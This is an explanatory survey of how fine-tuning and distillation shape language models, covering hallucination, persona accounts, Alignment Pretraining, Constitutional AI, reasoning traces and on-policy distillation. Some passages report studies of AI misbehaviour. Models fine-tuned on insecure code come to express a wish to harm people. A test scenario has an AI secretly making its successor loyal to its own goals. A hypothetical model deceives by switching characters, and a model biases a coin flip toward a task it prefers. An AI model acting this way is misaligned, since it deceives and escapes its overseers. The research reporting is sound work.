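After a model had memorised facts its base model did not know, it got almost half of the questions about highly known facts wrong, although the base model had always answered such questions correctly. At the best stopping point, earlier in training, it still got 95.6% of them right. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In training sets that mixed the two, every ten percentage points of memorised unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while the same amount of known facts raised it by about 0.7.

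The damage also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. Training a model on answers that were new to it for questions like "Where is this place?" could make it worse at questions like "Who founded this company?" The model seems to have learned a general habit of answering even when it lacks the information.

The table is also relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model did best after training on facts it sometimes got wrong. Its accuracy on facts of that kind was then 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. If fine-tuning taught only a format, the highly known facts should have worked just as well. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but that fine-tuning affects how well a model can use it.

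Engineers can limit the damage by stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answer to every unknown question to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. The model trained on the changed answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the questions, it gave fewer right answers (36% instead of 43%) but far fewer wrong ones (22% instead of 57%).

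Later work helps explain why this succeeds. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a study in which models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data, whether those were confidently stated names or "I don't know". Another study it reviews found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and only short factual questions, so the size of the effect in long answers is uncertain.

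### What an answer implies about the speaker

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pretraining produces a language model that can simulate many characters, or personas, and later training adjusts one of them, the Assistant. In this account, training on an answer, such as a confident reply to an unfamiliar question, makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give it.

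This resembles the recipe example, except that the evidence comes from training instead of the prompt. Suppose a model's predictions for the Assistant are a mixture of a competent programmer (90%), a careless one (9%) and a malicious one (1%). Asked for ordinary code, they would write code with a security hole 1%, 30% and 80% of the time, respectively. After one answer with a security hole, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three to about 20%, 61% and 18%. A real training step changes these probabilities much less, but thousands of similar examples shift them in the same direction.

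The malicious character would also behave badly in matters unrelated to code. This would explain why models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. If the prompts ask for insecure code, all three characters would write it, so the answer does not show which one is speaking. As the account predicts, models trained with such prompts did not become broadly harmful.

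Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger when fine-tuning made the model harmful. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how harmful the model was. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the harmful behaviour seems to draw on something the model learned from human writing.

Descriptions, as well as demonstrations, can shape the Assistant. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin's answers. Human writing contains many descriptions of AI systems, including plenty about machines that turn against their makers.

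### Text about how AIs behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove almost everything about AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other. Further versions received the artificial documents only late in pretraining.

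The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two options. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of them. All the models then had the same further training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option in the situations the documents covered.

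| Text about AI in pretraining | Before further training (%) | After it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Almost none | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Added bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Added bad behaviour, last 9% only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Added bad behaviour, last billion tokens only | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Added good behaviour, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Added good behaviour, last 9% only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
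| Added good behaviour, last billion tokens only | 0.9 | 15.2 |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had the largest lasting effect. They also reduced the rate of bad choices before further training from 40% to 6% in the 1,503 situations that no document covered. Including documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining did not change the rate in those situations.

Further training reduced these effects but did not remove them all. The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with good examples throughout shrank from about 36 points to 22. The benefit of removing text about AI shrank from 14 points to 4. Most differences in personality, such as how manipulative a model's answers were, disappeared.

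Surprisingly, the models trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up behaving better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But the rate of bad choices also dropped sharply at the start of the last stage of pretraining, even though the share of bad examples had not changed. They have no clear explanation for that drop.

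The researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The further training also left out reinforcement learning and mostly covered other dangers, such as toxic language, so it may have removed less than a company's full training would. OLMo 3, an ordinary open model of about the same size, chose the bad option 15.2% of the time without these added documents.

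### Objections to the persona account

Tice and colleagues also tested stories about admirable AIs, which should help if models learn a character from examples. They used old novels rewritten to include such an AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents, but they also contained less about AI behaviour and were less similar to the test, and either difference could be the reason. The documents hardly changed broad personality traits such as extraversion, so they may have taught the models what AIs do in certain dilemmas more than what kind of character the Assistant is. They also did not protect the models against later damage, as all four main models became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

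Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AIs lead to more malign assistants. After further training, this held only for the models that had been trained on the descriptions late.

Language models sometimes behave in ways that don't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. This is plausible, but it makes the idea that models portray characters hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and any other behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal.

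It is also unclear whether the Assistant accounts for everything a trained model does. In one experiment, a user proposes to flip a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model then continues the user's message instead of writing the Assistant's reply. In one example, it assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many variants, its base model usually assigned about 50% to each result. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model writes other characters, or they may belong to the model as a whole.

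A system could deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, he would be telling the truth, so someone looking for signs of a dishonest character would find none.

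Reinforcement learning may weaken the persona account further. AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal very effectively with no human games to imitate, so its behaviour can't have come from a human character. Marks and colleagues think enough reinforcement learning could produce similar behaviour in language models. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it plausibly will.

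## Training on answers written by stronger models, from 2022

InstructGPT learned from demonstrations that people wrote. From late 2022, researchers increasingly had language models write the demonstrations instead, but the training method was still supervised fine-tuning.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 invent the tasks as well as the answers:

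1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and an example answer.
2. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3 itself, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
3. GPT-3 wrote examples of each new task, including an input if the task needed one, such as a paragraph to summarise.
4. The program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones, and tasks that involved images. The rest joined the pool, and the process repeated from step 2.
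5. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, GPT-3 generated the answer first and then wrote an input to match. When it wrote the inputs first, they were skewed towards one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences.

Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338. Only 54% of a sample of 200 examples were valid in every respect. After fine-tuning, GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers on 119 unfamiliar language tasks still rose from 6.8 to 39.9. A version of InstructGPT fine-tuned on human demonstrations scored 40.8.

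GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so it can hardly have learned new facts from its own answers. Before fine-tuning, it usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text. Like InstructGPT, it seems to have learned mainly to use abilities it already had.

Wang and colleagues also kept the instructions and inputs but replaced GPT-3's answers with those of a more advanced InstructGPT model. A model trained on the new answers did 10% better in human ratings. By contrast, adding more of GPT-3's own examples had almost stopped helping after about 16,000 instructions.

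Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers written by a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They generated this data with a simplified version of the Self-Instruct process for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

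Five of the researchers judged the comparison. It covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts, so it was a poor test of knowledge. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

### A model that revises its own demonstrations

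A model's first answer is not always the best demonstration it can write. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this fact to train a less harmful assistant at Anthropic. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. The first stage of their method worked as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app for the purpose.
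2. Ask the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle. It points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer accordingly. The new answer advises against the hacking and gives the reasons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles, chosen at random from a list of 16.
5. Fine-tune a base model on the original prompts and the revised answers.

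The student never trains on the harmful first answer or the criticism, so it learns to give the revised answer straight away, without the extra instructions the teacher needed.

The researchers used 182,831 of these prompts, 42,496 of them written by people and the rest by a model. Four revisions per prompt produced about 731,000 demonstrations. They added about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers to keep the student useful. Nobody labelled any answer as harmful or harmless, although people had written the principles and rated answers to train the original helpful model.

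The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Small models revised their answers better when they criticised them first, but large models did about as well when Bai and colleagues asked for a rewrite directly. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the instruction to rewrite.

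Crowd workers rated the student less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only model, and more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. After a second stage, reinforcement learning with a model's judgements as part of the reward, they rated it less harmful than both.

### What the raters missed

By 2023, several projects had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT itself. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on conversations that users had posted online.

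Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but training on more conversations didn't. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

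| Base model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 short factual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The raters had responded to the style of the answers. When a student model was asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, its answer had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT's did. Every difference on the list was wrong. Most crowd workers could not have noticed this without expert knowledge or a lot of checking. GPT-4 showed the same preferences as the crowd workers when used as a judge.

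The decline on factual questions has at least two possible causes. ChatGPT's answers contain many facts that LLaMA doesn't have, so copying them could teach it to guess, as happened when Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unfamiliar facts. But the test accepts only answers that exactly match the reference, so a chatty answer can be marked wrong even if its fact is right. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. The last column of the table gives some support to the second explanation, since those 6,000 examples taught the short format that the test requires.

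### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

An answer gives the teacher model's conclusion but not the steps that led to it. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, demonstrates each of those steps. Reasoning traces became a common training material in 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

DeepSeek's earlier R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, describes how it used them to make a more readable model:

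1. Collect thousands of R1-Zero's traces that are readable and lead to the right answer.
2. Have people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, use these as examples for another model to rewrite more, and have people check the results.
3. Fine-tune a model on the rewritten traces, then apply reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language.
4. Have this model attempt many problems, keep the good attempts, and fine-tune on them together with other material such as writing and role-play.
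5. Apply reinforcement learning again, this time for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

Researchers call the selection in step 4 rejection sampling. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, this step produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 others. The company then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on these 800,000 examples.

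*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the students with 32 billion and 70 billion weights outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion weights, and that model did worse than the student of the same size. A small model may almost never produce a long, successful chain of reasoning by itself, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reward.

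### A thousand traces

Later projects used far fewer examples. *s1* (2025) narrowed 59,000 collected questions down to 1,000, each with a trace from a Google reasoning model. Fine-tuning on these was enough for strong reasoning performance, much as LIMA had found that a small set of examples was enough to teach a model to follow instructions.

The s1 project also controlled how long the model reasoned. A program could cut the reasoning short, or add the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped, to make it continue. Accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, but *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that this pattern came mainly from cutting the reasoning short, and that it also appeared in models that had not been trained on traces. Stopping any model partway through a problem lowers its score, so the pattern is not evidence of what the s1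 model learned from the thousand traces.

Li, Cao and colleagues (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 of R1's traces. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Changing fewer than 5% of the weights gave similar results.

These gains are much larger than those in the ChatGPT imitation study, but the two findings are compatible. The Qwen model already scored 84.8% on a set of easier competition problems, so it had most of the necessary mathematics before it was trained on any traces. LLaMA lacked the facts it needed, and training on conversations about other subjects did not supply them. The reasoning projects also trained and tested their student models on the same kinds of task.

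### Whether the reasoning has to be right

Li and colleagues damaged their training examples in different ways to find out which part of a trace a model learns from. They used 4,618 correct traces from QwQ, another reasoning model, except in one test, which used about the same number of traces with wrong answers. The averages cover four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training examples | Average score (%) |
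|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. Training on correct traces raised the average score by 9.6 points, and training on wrong ones raised it by 6.4, a third less. Small differences are also unreliable. Each of the AIME's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points on that test, and removing 20% of the "wait" phrases lowered the average more than removing 50% did. But breaking up the order of the steps lowered scores by too much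 to dismiss as noise.

Training on the written-up solutions alone made the model worse, even though they were correct and explained every step. They leave out the failed attempts, just as recordings of a good driver leave out how to get back from the edge of the road. A full trace demonstrates recovery because it includes mistakes and the steps that correct them.

Partly damaged traces also taught the student a style of reasoning without the skill. When Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the student wrote nine times as much as the original model and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, but its average score was 53.5%, lower than the original model's.

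Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test of whether the answers used for training need to be correct. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 traces with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. Student models trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on traces with right answers, and 94.7% of their improvement.

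The students had not simply memorised the wrong answers. One base model initially solved 13.1% of the training problems. It solved 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those problems and 36.4% after training on right ones.

A trace with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a third of 20-step traces will contain a mistake, but 98% of the steps a student copies from the full set will still be correct. The wrong traces also came more often from hard problems, which may have made them more instructive in other ways. The experiment therefore shows that checking final answers adds little, but it doesn't show that students can learn from bad reasoning.

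The number of different problems also mattered little. Training on 500 problems with 128 attempts at each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts at each, counting only the successful attempts. Student models improved even when trained only on problems their base models could already solve. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on traces mainly teaches a model to organise its existing knowledge into long, step-by-step reasoning.

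Shortening the traces works only up to a point. *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that students learned well from shortened traces that kept the main steps, but not from heavily simplified ones. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) similarly found that the variety of approaches in a trace mattered more than the exact details of each step.

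The choice of loss also affects what a student gets from long traces. Some researchers replace the usual loss for a recorded token, −ln p, with −p, where p is the probability the student gives that token. The slopes with respect to the token's score are:

slope of −ln p: −(1 − p)

slope of −p: −p(1 − p)

For a token with a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99 under the usual loss and −0.0099 under the second, so the second loss has little effect on tokens that the student finds very unlikely. Yu and colleagues found that the second loss worked better on simple traces and worse on complex ones. This is probably because complex traces contain steps the student rarely takes, such as abandoning an approach halfway, and only the usual loss has a steep enough slope to teach them.

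### Why traces helped more on easier problems

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a trace adds to an answer alone. Their student model was Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with three billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K, which is at primary-school level, and MATH, which comes from competitions.

| Training examples | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
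|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| With traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| With traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| With traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

One GSM8K problem is about a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months for nine years. A student trained only on answers learns to write 999,000 straight after the question, so it must do the whole calculation at once. A trace divides the calculation into steps. A year has three four-month periods, so the man drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. The student can probably do each step already, and the traces teach it to write the steps down.

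On MATH, students trained on the traces scored between 1 and 5 points higher than students trained on the answers alone. MATH solutions usually take more steps than GSM8K solutions, and one mistake can spoil them. A student that gets each step right 86% of the time will finish a four-step problem correctly 55% of the time, but a twelve-step problem only 16% of the time. The steps are also harder, and a few thousand examples can't teach much of the mathematics a student lacks. Training on the answers alone probably worked better on MATH than on GSM8K because many MATH answers are small numbers that are easier to guess.

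Commercial services often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so missing steps could also explain the small gain. But when Allouah and colleagues used fuller traces from an open model with seven billion weights, which had been trained on R1's outputs, the results were similar, at about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. This suggests the student was the main limit. The comparison isn't conclusive, because these traces stopped after 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for many competition problems.

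### What students keep of a teacher's manner

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely their student models' style matched ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way every time, they also compared two sets of its answers with each other.

| Measure | LLaMA | Student with the most imitation data | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
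| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By most of these measures, the student's answers resembled ChatGPT's almost as much as ChatGPT's answers resembled one another. The student learned ChatGPT's style but little of its factual accuracy. Alpaca likewise wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT because its teacher did.

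The students also learned some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour. As they trained on more of its conversations, they became less toxic on prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, and they learned to decline in a similar way, without their developers labelling any answers as harmful. This effect depends on what the training examples include, however. Alpaca still produced toxic text and stereotypes, and Stanford took down its public demonstration partly because the content filters were inadequate. Alpaca's training examples were generated from 175 ordinary tasks, which probably gave its teacher few reasons to refuse.

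A teacher model's writing style may be a deliberate choice by its developer. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. The company warns that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1's student models train on text in this style, so they can learn it along with the mathematics.

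A student model can pick up its teacher's name. If the training conversations include ChatGPT's answers to questions about what it is, the student learns to answer the same way. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that a developer collected another company's outputs on purpose, since people had posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web. A model that gives its own name may still have been trained on another model's outputs, because a developer can delete the wrong name from the examples or add examples with the right one. This kind of editing works only for traits that are visible in the text.

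## A teacher that grades the student's own attempts, from 2023

Like other cloned policies, a student trained only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Reasoning traces help a little, but they only show the teacher correcting its own mistakes, and a smaller student makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't, such as dropping a minus sign.

DAgger deals with the same problem by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to text, with a larger language model as the expert.

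### The training loop

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, at a temperature of 1 so that its answers vary.
2. The teacher processes the student's answer. At every position, it computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. A program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the difference.
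5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The student writes the answers and the teacher only grades them. The teacher can process a finished answer in one pass, whereas writing one takes a pass for every token, so the student, which takes less compute to run, does the slower step.

Agarwal and colleagues' generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) has a setting for what share of the training text the student writes. At 0 it is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and at 1 it is fully on-policy, meaning the student writes all the text. The researchers started with students already fine-tuned with supervision, because the teacher's probabilities are of little use when the student writes gibberish. The students had 77 million to 800 million weights and the teacher about three billion. On-policy training improved the students by about twice as much as earlier distillation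 methods did (2.1 times for summaries, 1.7 for translation and 1.9 for arithmetic).

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, treated the same process as reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. If P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's, the reward is:

score = ln P(token) − ln Q(token)

In the onion example, the cook gets +0.56 for stirring, which the chef does more often than the cook, 0 for adding salt, and −1.39 for turning down the heat. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Gu and colleagues also add the scores of later tokens to each token's score, since an early choice affects everything that follows. Thinking Machines used only each token's own score and found no benefit in including later ones.

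The teacher can give a correct step a low score or a wrong one a high score. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, because that was predictable from the earlier working.

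### Forward and reverse KL

Averaged over the cook's own choices, the scores come to −0.331, which is KL(Q‖P) with the sign reversed. Researchers call KL(P‖Q) forward KL and this direction reverse KL:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]

The choice between them matters most when the student can't represent everything the teacher does. Suppose a chef roasts lamb either slowly at about 150°C or quickly at about 210°C, equally often, with a standard deviation of 5°C around each. The cook can learn only a single bell curve. Gu and colleagues use a similar fit to illustrate the difference.

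| What the cook learns | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Average 180°C, standard deviation 30°C | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Average 150°C, standard deviation 5°C | 35.3 | 0.7 |

Forward KL favours the wide curve because it weights each temperature by how often the chef uses it, so the penalty is enormous for a cook who never roasts at 210°C. But the wide curve's most probable temperature is 180°C, which the chef almost never uses. Reverse KL weights each temperature by how often the cook uses it, so it favours the narrow curve, and the penalty for ignoring the chef's other method is only ln 2, or about 0.7.

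This problem arises when a small student lacks the capacity to represent all of a large teacher's ways of answering separately. A single choice between two tokens doesn't cause it, because a language model can easily give each token a probability of one half. Gu and colleagues argue that a student with too little capacity should concentrate on a few good ways of answering. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best direction of KL divergence depends on the task. Reverse KL often gave better answers, especially at a temperature of 1, but they were less varied.

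On-policy training can use forward KL instead of reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL on the student's own text for several of their main results. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on an engineering model, also uses it, comparing the teacher's 32 most probable tokens individually and treating the rest as one option.

With reverse KL, if the program scores only the tokens the student writes, a good step that the student never tries never gets a score. Engineers therefore usually fine-tune the student on some of the teacher's text first, so that it has some chance of working the way the teacher does.

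### A score for every token

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an answer of 1,000 tokens a single reward, while a teacher scores every token. To measure the difference, Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps to reach its final level. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in fewer than ten steps, and Thinking Machines estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

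This method still depends on reinforcement learning, which produced the teacher. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to finding a good strategy, and that copying a strategy takes little computation once another model has it.

The teacher's scores also let engineers reuse prompts. A model trained repeatedly on one problem with reinforcement learning often memorises the answer. In another test, Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student came close to its teacher's level on a mathematics competition.

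### Qwen3's comparison

The best-known evidence for the method comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team took an eight-billion-weight model already trained on larger models' answers and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and coding prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, %) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
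| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours presumably exclude the teacher's training, which had itself included reinforcement learning, so the comparison is most relevant to a company that already has a large model and wants smaller ones.

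The Qwen team also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation, but didn't change with reinforcement learning. But the competition has only 30 questions, so the student went from solving 27 to solving 28. It also solved one more question on AIME 2025.

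Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion with a smaller Qwen model and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled students were clearly ahead with few attempts, but the untrained base model caught up when given enough. In their account, the teacher helps the student find good solutions sooner, but the student could already have produced them. This is stronger evidence than the earlier result of one extra question a year, although it covers only one small student model and mathematics.

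Thinking Machines repeated the distillation part of Qwen's experiment. It fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 examples, which brought the model's score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The table compares the number of arithmetic operations this took with the number needed to reach 70% by fine-tuning on more of a teacher's answers.

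| Way of getting from 60% to about 70% | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Another 1.6 million examples | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The saving is about ninefold if the teacher's answers already exist, and about 30-fold if the teacher has to write them. However, Thinking Machines didn't run the larger fine-tuning but estimated its result by extending a trend, and it took its reinforcement learning figures from Qwen's report. It also calculated the teacher's operations for a 32-billion-weight model, although the teacher it used had eight billion weights and worked slightly better.

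### Merging specialists

By 2026, companies were also using on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. When a model learns one field after another through reinforcement learning, each stage tends to damage the skills it learned earlier. Companies therefore train a separate specialist model for each field, then use all the specialists as teachers for a single student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that these teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model with different further training.

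*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning entirely with this method. The company trained more than ten specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The student then minimised a weighted sum of reverse KLs on its own text:

loss = Σ wᵢ KL(student ‖ teacher i)

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) named this approach multi-teacher on-policy distillation. According to a follow-up paper, *MOPD* (2026), the resulting model, with 309 billion weights, matched or outperformed the relevant specialist on most tests. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion weights. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation per prompt.

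Engineers disagree about how much of the teacher's output the student needs. DeepSeek argues that scoring only the token the student wrote makes updates noisy and training often unstable. It therefore compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Storing all the teachers' probabilities would take too much space, so the system saves the values from each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed. In the larger V4 model, that layer has 7,168 values per token, about an eighteenth of the number of probabilities.

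Smaller experiments found little benefit from comparing more tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring one sampled token worked about as well as comparing the 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. *MOPD* also found little difference between the two methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the other tokens' probabilities may matter more when there are many specialists, but none of these experiments tested that at DeepSeek's scale.

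Training a student only to copy its teachers does little to make it better than they are. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how the developers of MiMo-V2.5 added a reward for the final result to the teachers' scores. They also included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to keep the student stable on prompts where the other teachers would push it towards unfamiliar behaviour.

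### Learning from an earlier version

An earlier version of a model can serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, but fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them made it worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped only partly. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

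| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents alone | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

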